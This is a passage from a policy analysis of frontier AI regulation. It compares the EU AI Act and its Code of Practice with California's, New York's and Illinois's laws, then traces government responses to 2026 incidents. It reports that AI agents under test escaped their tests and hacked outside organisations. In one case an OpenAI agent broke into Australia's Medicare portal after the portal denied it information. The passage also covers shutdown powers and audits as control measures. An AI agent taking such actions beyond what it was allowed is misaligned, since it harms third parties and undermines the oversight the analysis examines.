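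Randomly assigning auditors would be difficult while only a handful of organisations can do the work, since a developer might get one with no experience of its kind of model. A state could ask several qualified auditors to bid and choose one itself, or pay auditors from a levy on developers. Repeat checks are easier to adopt, since a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on a stored copy of the same model.

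### Whether auditors need prescriptive rules

An auditor needs a standard to judge a developer against. If the law requires only that a risk analysis be "adequate", two competent auditors could disagree about the same analysis, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. The developer might then hire the more lenient one. Auditors also want to protect themselves if a model they approved later causes harm, and the simplest defence is that they checked every item on an official list.

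If governments turn to auditors because they distrust developers, the auditors may therefore ask for more detailed rules. Størkersen's findings suggest that companies will add detail even if the government doesn't, because they expect auditors to look for it.

The extra detail can go into process-based criteria, such as whether a developer's theft-risk analysis covered bribed employees, whether someone outside the security team reviewed it, and whether the company fixed the weaknesses it found. But auditors may come to favour prescriptive criteria, such as requiring offline storage, because they can confirm within minutes that a measure exists, while judging whether a weakness has been fixed could take weeks.

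Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected, so that audits don't become box-ticking. The regulator must then trust the auditor's judgement, much as it must trust the developer's under a process-based rule. This may be easier, since the auditor doesn't profit from releasing the model. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of AI evaluation and about evaluators' independence. An honest auditor would still mislead the regulator if its tests were unreliable.

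The Gujarat experiment tested whether auditors would report pollution readings honestly. They compared the readings with numerical limits and didn't have to judge whether a plant's plans were wise, so the experiment can't settle whether the same incentives would work for matters of judgement. Some could backfire. If auditors earned more whenever a second auditor agreed with them, they would have reason to use the same checklist and avoid raising an unusual concern, even a correct one. A government that copied the scheme for AI could limit accuracy bonuses to facts that a second team can establish, such as test results and access logs, and pay a flat fee for the auditor's opinion of the rest.

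## Frontier AI laws and codes as written

Under the frontier AI laws passed so far, developers write most of the standard that an auditor would judge them against. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all make the largest developers assess and manage their own risks, usually through a written safety framework. The laws differ in how much they specify, who reads the results and how much a breach can cost.

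### The European Union's act and code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure.

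The act states these duties in a few lines. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the code to show the Commission that it complies with the act, and one that doesn't sign must show this some other way. Most of the leading American developers signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

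Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework, analyses each systemic risk, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and applies safety and security measures. It must analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also describe how it intends the model to behave. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them.

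The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It receives the framework and a report on each model, while the public may get only summaries. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, or restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

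For the first year, the Commission had to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so the texts are better evidence of what lawmakers chose than of how strictly officials will apply the rules.

### Three states with one template

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and so does most of Illinois's SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two.

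All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework covering ten topics, publish a report with each new model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models.

| | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks | Main disclosures | Maximum penalty |
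|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, within a detailed code | AI Office, with some outside evaluation | Framework, model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California | The developer | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
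| New York | The developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | The developer | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; independent auditors from 2028 | As in New York, plus audit reports | As in New York |

The EU relies mainly on a regulator that can read confidential documents, while the states rely more on publication, so that researchers, journalists and employees can notice when a company's conduct doesn't match its framework. Publication requires fewer officials, but outsiders can only compare what they can see. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions where possible.

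The EU's maximum fines are also much higher than the states'. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, while any of the three states could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. Even for the smallest company that the heavier state duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. If a state caught one violation in five, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $200,000. Total fines could be higher if a court treated one lapse as several violations, and a public lawsuit would hurt a company in other ways.

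### New York's law, clause by clause

The RAISE Act combines several kinds of duty in a short text, so it is useful for trying out the classification. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) contains the amended version.

The clause "write, implement, comply with" requires a large developer to produce a framework and follow it. This requirement is process-based because the developer chooses the controls. The same sentence requires the developer to publish the framework. Under the National Academies' test, how that duty is classified depends on the purpose of the disclosure. New York's findings refer to competition and public trust, which suggests a prescriptive duty to inform customers, but they also refer to accountability, which suggests that disclosure is meant to make the firm manage itself better.

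*"Defining and assessing thresholds."* The developer decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special treatment, so this requirement is also process-based. The act defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. These numbers only determine what the developer has to analyse, because no clause forbids it from creating a catastrophic risk, as an outcome-based rule with such numbers usually would.

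The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. A developer might argue that it complies by explaining that it uses none. The state could reply that a developer can't "handle" something by not doing it. The two readings differ in how much the clause demands, but the clause is process-based under both.

The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices" that protect unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders. This resembles the process-based version of the theft rule in the first section. The act specifies what the developer must protect but doesn't require particular measures such as locks, logs or passwords.

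The developer must review its framework "at least once per year" and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These are precise instructions about a process, so they make the duty more specific without making it prescriptive.

The report on each new model must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. These prescriptive duties are easy to meet and to check, but they have almost nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe.

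A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. This fits better as a broadly worded prescriptive rule than as an outcome-based one. Although the aim is that nobody should be misled, the rule forbids a particular act whether or not anyone believes the statement.

The legislature wrote the first of these clauses as a process-based duty, but a developer can make part of it prescriptive by putting specific promises in its framework. If the framework promises that two employees will approve every copy of the weights, and the developer lets one employee approve a copy alone, the state can seek a fine.

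Each specific promise therefore exposes a developer to legal risk, and a competitor that promises only "appropriate access controls" takes on less. New York reduces this problem a little by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier California draft called for a protocol describing testing procedures "in specific detail". The legislature replaced that protocol with the framework, so the final law gives developers more room to be vague.

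### Which incidents developers must report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but they define these narrowly. Under the New York text, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

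If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and kept them for later use, the developer would apparently have no duty to report the theft under this definition, because nobody had been hurt. Yet a report would help the state most at that point, before anyone used the stolen model. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

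Near misses are the main source of evidence when catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data, but the state definitions exclude many of them. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should carry out SB 53, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and colleagues say the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York could partly fix this without a new statute. Its office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. Regulations can't easily change a definition the legislature enacted, but the office might have the power to add a separate duty to report attempted thefts.

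### When the European code names measures

The EU code is harder to classify than the state laws because it describes the process in much more detail. It covers who inside the company is responsible for each risk, what a model report must contain, when outsiders should evaluate a model and how much time testers normally need. Most of these details still concern process, as would a rule that set the headings and review dates of a theft-risk analysis.

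Under the security commitment, the developer sets a security goal that identifies which attackers it intends to stop. The commitment then lists measures such as multi-factor login, encryption of stored weights and a register of the devices that hold them. The list is prescriptive on its own, but a developer may replace an item with another measure that achieves the same objective.

One commitment therefore contains all three kinds of rule. Setting the goal is process-based, the default list is prescriptive, and the exception is outcome-based. The best single label is probably "prescriptive, with an outcome-based alternative", but a reader who gives the exception more weight could reasonably disagree.

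Developers will treat the list as compulsory if the AI Office's staff are as wary of alternatives as New Zealand's councils had reason to be after the leaky buildings crisis, but the list will be little more than advice if staff accept any plausible explanation.

How to classify the promise not to proceed with an unacceptable risk is also disputable. The promise can stop a release, as an outcome-based rule would, but the developer chooses the criteria and judges whether the risk is acceptable. In most cases, a regulator would therefore be checking whether the developer followed its own procedure. The promise would become a real limit on risk if the AI Office were willing to reject the criteria as too weak.

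| Duty | Where | Key words or content | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | All three states | "write, implement, comply with" (New York) | Process-based |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks | EU act | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Process-based, though "mitigate" could support an outcome-based reading |
| Stop if a risk is unacceptable | EU code | Developer applies its own criteria | Process-based; disputable |
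| Protect unreleased weights | All three states | "cybersecurity practices" (New York) | Process-based |
| Protect unreleased weights | EU code | Listed measures or an equivalent | Prescriptive, with an outcome-based alternative |
| Publish basic facts about a model | All three states | "release date" (New York) | Prescriptive |
| Report critical incidents | New York, Illinois | "72 hours" (Illinois) | Prescriptive |
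| Avoid misleading statements | All three states | "materially false or misleading" (New York) | Prescriptive, broadly worded |
| File ownership and contact details | New York, Illinois | "current disclosure statement" (New York) | Prescriptive |
| Pay for harm | General law | "rights or remedies under existing law" (New York) | Outcome-based, outside the AI acts |

The state laws mostly use prescriptive rules for information and process-based rules for safety. Legislators can tell whether a company met a 72-hour deadline, but they don't know which safeguard would stop a model from deceiving its testers.

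In New York and Illinois, a large developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither text lets officials refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

None of the three acts creates a new right for victims to sue. The New York and Illinois acts leave existing rights intact, so someone harmed by a model could still sue for negligence. The published frameworks might support such a claim by showing which precautions a developer had promised.

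### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much tougher. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) summarises the bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have made developers adopt a safety protocol before training a model, assess the risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have made them install a way to shut the model down, which is a prescriptive duty. The bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, an outcome-based duty, and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance.

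SB 1047 combined most of the responses to distrust. It would have required a specific safeguard, increased verification and limited what developers could decide for themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the problem was urgent, but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

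Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, used the phrase "trust but verify". It called for more openness about risks and safety practices, reporting of harmful events, and better protection for whistleblowers, but didn't endorse a particular bill.

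Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on these recommendations. The Senate analysis contrasted it with an approach that would dictate safety standards, and a California State Assembly committee analysis called it "very light-touch". SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the new board and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. An early draft still required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill. The bill kept strong protection for employees. A developer can't punish staff who deal with safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and a large developer has to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

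New York's legislation changed in a similar way. The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited some unreasonably risky releases and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. The amended act also omits the ban on risky releases. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), several state efforts after SB 1047 emphasized transparency more and liability less.

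### Trust, ignorance or bargaining

Lawmakers could have chosen process-based duties because they trusted developers, because they didn't know what to prescribe, or because nothing stronger could pass.

Their own explanations fit the second reason best. Newsom asked for evidence, and New York's findings refer to building an "evidence environment" and using the industry's expertise. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in ineffective rules and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. The delegation model also favours discretion under such uncertainty.

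Lawmakers trusted developers' competence enough to ask them to design their own controls. Singer and colleagues likewise say that SB 53 entrusts these decisions to companies because they hold much of the technical expertise. But lawmakers showed much less trust in companies' candour. The law forbids misleading statements, protects employees who contradict the company and lets members of the public report incidents themselves. The Senate analysis also expresses doubt about companies' intentions, warning that corporate incentives can put growth and profit ahead of public welfare.

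New York's legislature also required disclosure but left the choice of safeguards to developers. It acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them were giving consistent and sufficient information. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker warned that without such laws a few companies could escape accountability and make ordinary people bear the costs, according to Capitol News Illinois. The act he signed added independent audits to California's template. In these cases, distrust led lawmakers to require more verification, as it did after the disasters in other industries.

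Lawmakers' uncertainty about the right safeguards can't fully explain why the state laws name no measures for protecting model weights. Those measures are among the best understood, and the EU code lists some. One innocent explanation is that legislators may have kept technical lists out of the statutes, even where they could have written good ones, because a statute is harder to amend than a code.

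Another is that the states lacked the staff to enforce them. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries for SB 53, at about $2 million a year. Their work was to include reviewing incident reports, which later became the job of the Office of Emergency Services. Eight people could check whether documents were missing or contradictory, but they could hardly keep a list of technical measures up to date for the world's best-funded AI companies.

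The history also suggests that bargaining shaped these laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a weaker bill, SB 53, and New York's governor and legislature agreed to fines a tenth as large as those in the original version of their bill. Newsom's objection to singling out the largest models doesn't seem to have been decisive, because SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that narrows its main duties further. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 puts into law what major companies already claim to do. Supporters made the same point to legislators in arguing for the bill.

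Industry groups didn't get all they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, still opposed SB 53 in September 2025. But the large developers faced few new costs. As with Britain's offshore oil companies, it is hard to tell how much of the flexibility was justified and how much was due to the industry's influence.

A separate Illinois bill would more explicitly exchange an outcome-based rule for a process-based one. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to the EU's safety requirements would also count as compliance. A developer that complied would not have to pay for critical harms caused by mere carelessness.

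Close relationships among the people who design and carry out these rules further complicate the question of trust. Cuéllar, who helped lead California's expert group, contributed to Carnegie's report and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on that report, has moved to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, another contributor, has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. Officials who know how developers work can ask better questions, but people outside this small group may wonder whether its members trust one another too readily.

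CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists the three enacted laws, in California, New York and Illinois, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Counting these laws would overstate the agreement, because New York and Illinois adapted California's text instead of reaching the same answer independently. Connecticut passed a narrower law, which according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam concentrates on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection.

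The timing of these texts limits what they can show about distrust. Pritzker signed SB 315 at the start of July 2026, about a week before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so all four governments had settled on their approach before the public learned of a major breach at a frontier developer.

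## Government responses to the AI incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough before-and-after test of whether lost trust changes the kind of rule governments want. By early July, lawmakers in the EU and three American states had chosen to let frontier developers manage their own risks, and to check mainly what the developers disclosed. Over the next few months, the public learned that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software and the internet) had escaped from tests and hacked into outside organisations. If distrust leads to prescriptive rules, officials should then have begun asking for more of them.

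The test is only rough, because every government heard the news at about the same time and none can serve as an untouched comparison.

### The incidents and their disclosure

In February 2026, before the break-ins began, Anthropic released a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

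Anthropic's change gives regulators a reason to doubt that a developer's good intentions will survive competition, though it isn't evidence of poor candour, because Anthropic made it in public. Laws that rest on developers' own frameworks don't prevent such changes, because they let a developer rewrite its framework.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

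An intrusion in Australia did little damage but raises harder questions about candour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, denied it some information, the agent hacked in. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had seen patient records.

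The news took three months to reach the Prime Minister's office.

| Period | Days | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning had not reached the Prime Minister's office or the AI Safety Institute |

The first delay reflects on OpenAI's competence, since its monitoring missed an agent hacking a government website. The second delay, in reporting the breach, is the main reason to doubt its candour. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then reported the breach through an inbox for security tips from the public, even though Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,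 about a week earlier, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

In OpenAI's favour, it found the breach by searching the records of billions of runs, and it reported the breach even though no Australian law required it to. California's SB 53 probably didn't require a report either, given its narrow definition of an incident.

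A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 48 hours of recording it, Australia would have learned of it about 27 days sooner. The 54 days before that would have been the same, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach. Reducing them would take better monitoring, or someone else looking through the logs.

### California's recommendations

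On 18 September Governor Newsom responded with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It brought forward the work of carrying out SB 813 and AB 1405, the new laws on verifiers and auditors, and asked a state agency to assess four further changes:

- auditors working inside large developers' labs
- independent verification of developers' safety frameworks and risk reports
- a tested "kill switch" for frontier models
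- a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch. Because he considered similar measures before and after the incidents, his decisions are the closest thing to a controlled comparison.

The agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the proposals in more detail. The main ones are:

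| Recommendation | Response to distrust | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers | Delegate less | Undecided; the standards could be of any kind |
| Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment | Verify more | A check, compatible with any kind |
| Critical incidents reported within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Specify more, verify more | Prescriptive |
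| Developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down | Verify more | Outcome-based, if any method will do |
| The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Delegate less | A power for officials |
| The state can cap the use of AI to design its own successors | Delegate less, specify more | Prescriptive, once officials set a cap |
| Developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development | Verify more | Prescriptive |

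The clearest prescriptive safeguard is the cap on recursive self-improvement, the recommendations' term for AI that designs its successors. Under the cap, the state could forbid a particular way of working even if a developer had a plan for doing it safely. Most of the other proposals change who decides or who checks.

The baseline standards are the most important item on the list, and their content is still undecided. They would apply to all developers, and small developers may ask for specific instructions, as small American gas utilities did.

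Officials' ambitions seem to have grown between September and November. The executive order raised the possibility of verifying frameworks against standards that an independent organisation judged adequate, which would have left much of the standard-setting to private organisations. The November report gave that job to the state. Between the two documents, news of the Australian breach came out and four experts gave their advice, including Gillian Hadfield, who specialises in the design of regulatory systems. The change may owe as much to who wrote the report as to any further loss of trust.

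The recommendations also address a weakness in California's audit laws. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The report suggests that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers choose their own auditors. State assignment resembles one part of the Gujarat experiment. The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund public computing facilities rather than auditors.

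SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' list includes an increase. In the same week, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents. If he wins, the effect would be outcome-based, because the company would pay for what its agents did regardless of what its safety framework contained.

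The new measures will become law only if the legislature passes them, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement didn't mention state-set standards or the cap, which would restrict developers the most. California's previous strict AI bills became much milder before the governor signed them.

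### Australia's plan

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and create a regulator to enforce them. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Developers would have to maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards as the technology changes.

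On paper, this is close to the European and American laws from before the incidents. The duties to manage risks and to write a framework are process-based, and the duty on security appears to be too, though there is no draft bill to confirm it. Evaluation and reporting increase verification. The government has also promised "significant penalties", but it hasn't said how large they will be, which companies will be covered, or what counts as "rapidly".

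A cross-agency review of the Medicare breach came out the same day, and the government has accepted its 18 recommendations. One is that officials consider criminal penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, these might include a new offence for a company whose model behaves harmfully, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

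Such an offence would be outcome-based, since it applies only after harmful conduct, and it would let the company choose its own precautions. But the company wouldn't know in advance which precautions a court would consider reasonable, and experts don't yet agree on how to stop an agent from breaking out of a test.

The review also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents. Australia already restricts how officials can use some of the information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks, and a parliamentary committee wanted to extend this to frontier AI. Such protection can reduce the penalty needed to discourage companies from hiding incidents. In an invented example, a developer discovers a breach that has a 10% chance of becoming public if it keeps quiet. Reporting the breach costs a fine of $5 million. Hiding it costs the same fine plus an extra penalty,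 but only if the breach becomes public. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the extra penalty exceeds $45 million. If protection cut the fine for a reported breach to $1 million, the extra penalty would only need to exceed $5 million.

However, smaller fines for reported breaches also give developers less reason to prevent them. Australia could limit this effect by protecting the information in a report without protecting reckless companies.

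Australia's plan relies more on government expertise than California's does. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people would come from. Officials took almost 36 hours to see the September email reporting a breach and more than a week to escalate it, which suggests that the government also needs to improve its own processes.

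### The White House accord

The US government's main response remained voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't meet the National Academies' definition of regulation.

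The accord provides some verification through outside auditors, but it contains few specifics, sets no penalties and delegates almost everything. It also depends on the kind of promise that Anthropic had withdrawn seven months earlier. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports a complaint from California that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and the accord doesn't create one.

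The federal government had already been intervening in AI releases without a statute. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how a security concern Amazon raised about an Anthropic model earlier in the summer eventually led to export controls on Anthropic. The government also gave the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models the go-ahead before their wide release, though the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Officials used pressure and discretion to take some decisions away from developers, with no published standard for what was safe enough.

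Altman called that process "very productive". Even so, it left developers exposed to the kind of arbitrary official action that telephone companies feared.

### New knowledge or lost trust

After the summer, officials had reason to want new rules even if they trusted AI developers. They had learned that agents could escape from tests, attack strangers and go unnoticed for months, and this alone would justify better containment and wider reporting. California's executive order gives mainly this sort of reason. It cites agents defeating security protocols and people trying to use AI to make bioweapons, but doesn't accuse any company of dishonesty or mention Anthropic's abandoned pledge.

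This fits Newsom's explanation of his 2024 veto, when he said he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. By September 2026 he had some, and on this reading he changed his mind because of it.

Knowledge of the hazard explains the proposals for shutdown and reporting better than it explains the rest. If Newsom still trusted the companies, he could have given them the same facts and asked them to improve their frameworks. His wish for the state to set standards and choose auditors suggests that he doubted their judgement or motives. When he released the recommendations, he accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", which criticised the companies' intentions as well as the president's policy.

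The two explanations overlap, though. Someone who learns that a developer missed a break-in for 54 days learns about the technology and also loses confidence in the developer's competence. People can also know about the incidents and still prefer the existing approach. Singer and colleagues published their study of SB 53 eight days before California's recommendations. They treat the break-ins as documented evidence of serious risk, but they examine how to carry out a law that trusts developers to design their own controls.

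Lost trust is easier to see in Australia, where ministers called the damage minor and complained mostly about how OpenAI behaved afterwards. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. According to The Insider's *Australia tightens control over AI*, a Russian-language summary of Australian coverage, junior minister Andrew Charlton said that reports must be timely, complete and properly addressed, and that OpenAI's met none of these requirements. Mandatory notification, a main element of the new plan, responds directly to that complaint.

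In October, Australia's cybersecurity agency warned that AI posed an "unprecedented" threat. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that the agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%. Many of the attacks came from foreign hackers, some linked to governments, so distrust of AI developers has little to do with them. Burke added that the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is right, even an honest company that took a month to report a flaw would give attackers time to exploit it.

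The plan predated the breach. Australia created an office to oversee national AI standards in July, two months before OpenAI reported the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Charlton said that the incident had confirmed the government's existing priorities. The breach probably made the plan more urgent and increased its emphasis on notification, without changing its basic design.

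A better test would compare this breach with a similar one that a company had reported the next day. If ministers had responded to both in the same way, learning of the breach would explain their response. Any difference would show the effect of the company's candour. Anthropic's break-ins can't be used for this comparison because they dated back to April and became public only at the end of July.

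### Elections

Politicians also had elections to consider. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls Newsom a likely presidential contender in 2028 and links his change of position to growing public alarm. According to the Miami Herald, he was already speaking about resentment of AI as a force in future elections by May, before the public knew of any of the break-ins.

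Some Californians wanted an AI regulator before the incidents, so the incidents can't be the source of all the demand for state control. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), dated 4 February, is the California Attorney General's official summary of a proposed ballot measure. The measure would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission and required developers to submit safety plans to it and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities.

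Electoral politics explains the timing and tone of California's response better than its content. A large fine would probably satisfy an angry voter as much as a licensing scheme for auditors would, and fines are much easier to describe in a speech. The recommendations also came out two weeks after the November elections, too late to help any candidate in them, though early enough to help in a presidential campaign.

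In Australia, Albanese gave a related reason more openly. He wants investment in data centres, many of which face local opposition, and he said that "social licence is absolutely critical", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). His government needs voters to trust AI companies enough to accept their data centres nearby. The kind of rule Australia adopts hardly matters for that purpose, as long as people believe somebody is enforcing it.

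### What the developers asked for

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. The company emailed the Australian inbox the same day, California time. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to *Australia tightens oversight of artificial intelligence* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. Anthropic also said it was encouraged by California's report, particularly on independent evaluation.

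A developer may ask for binding rules for several reasons. It may think they are necessary, or it may want to slow down without falling behind rivals, which is possible only if the rules bind everyone. It may also prefer written requirements to officials' discretion and, in the United States, a single federal law to a different one in each state.

The last motive puts developers at odds with Newsom. He asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", in the words of Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal minimum would let every state add requirements, so a company that wants one national rule needs a federal maximum.

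Developers' wishes don't explain what governments did, however. Only Washington could give developers a national rule, so if governments had been following their wishes, the strongest response should have come from there. Instead, Washington offered a voluntary accord, and a state that developers would presumably like Congress to overrule proposed the strictest measures.

### Why Washington and Sacramento disagreed

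The federal and California governments had taken positions on AI regulation before the break-ins, so each could treat them as support for what it already believed. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that called for national AI standards and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports Trump's argument that excessive state regulation was stifling the industry. In Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), Newsom's office accused the administration in March 2026 of failing to pass even basic protections.

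Newsom and Trump also distrusted different people. In his order, Newsom complained of "a failure of leadership" by the president and Congress, so part of the case for state rules was that nobody else would make any. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy" and worried more about falling behind China, so in his view a cautious regulator could do more damage than a careless developer.

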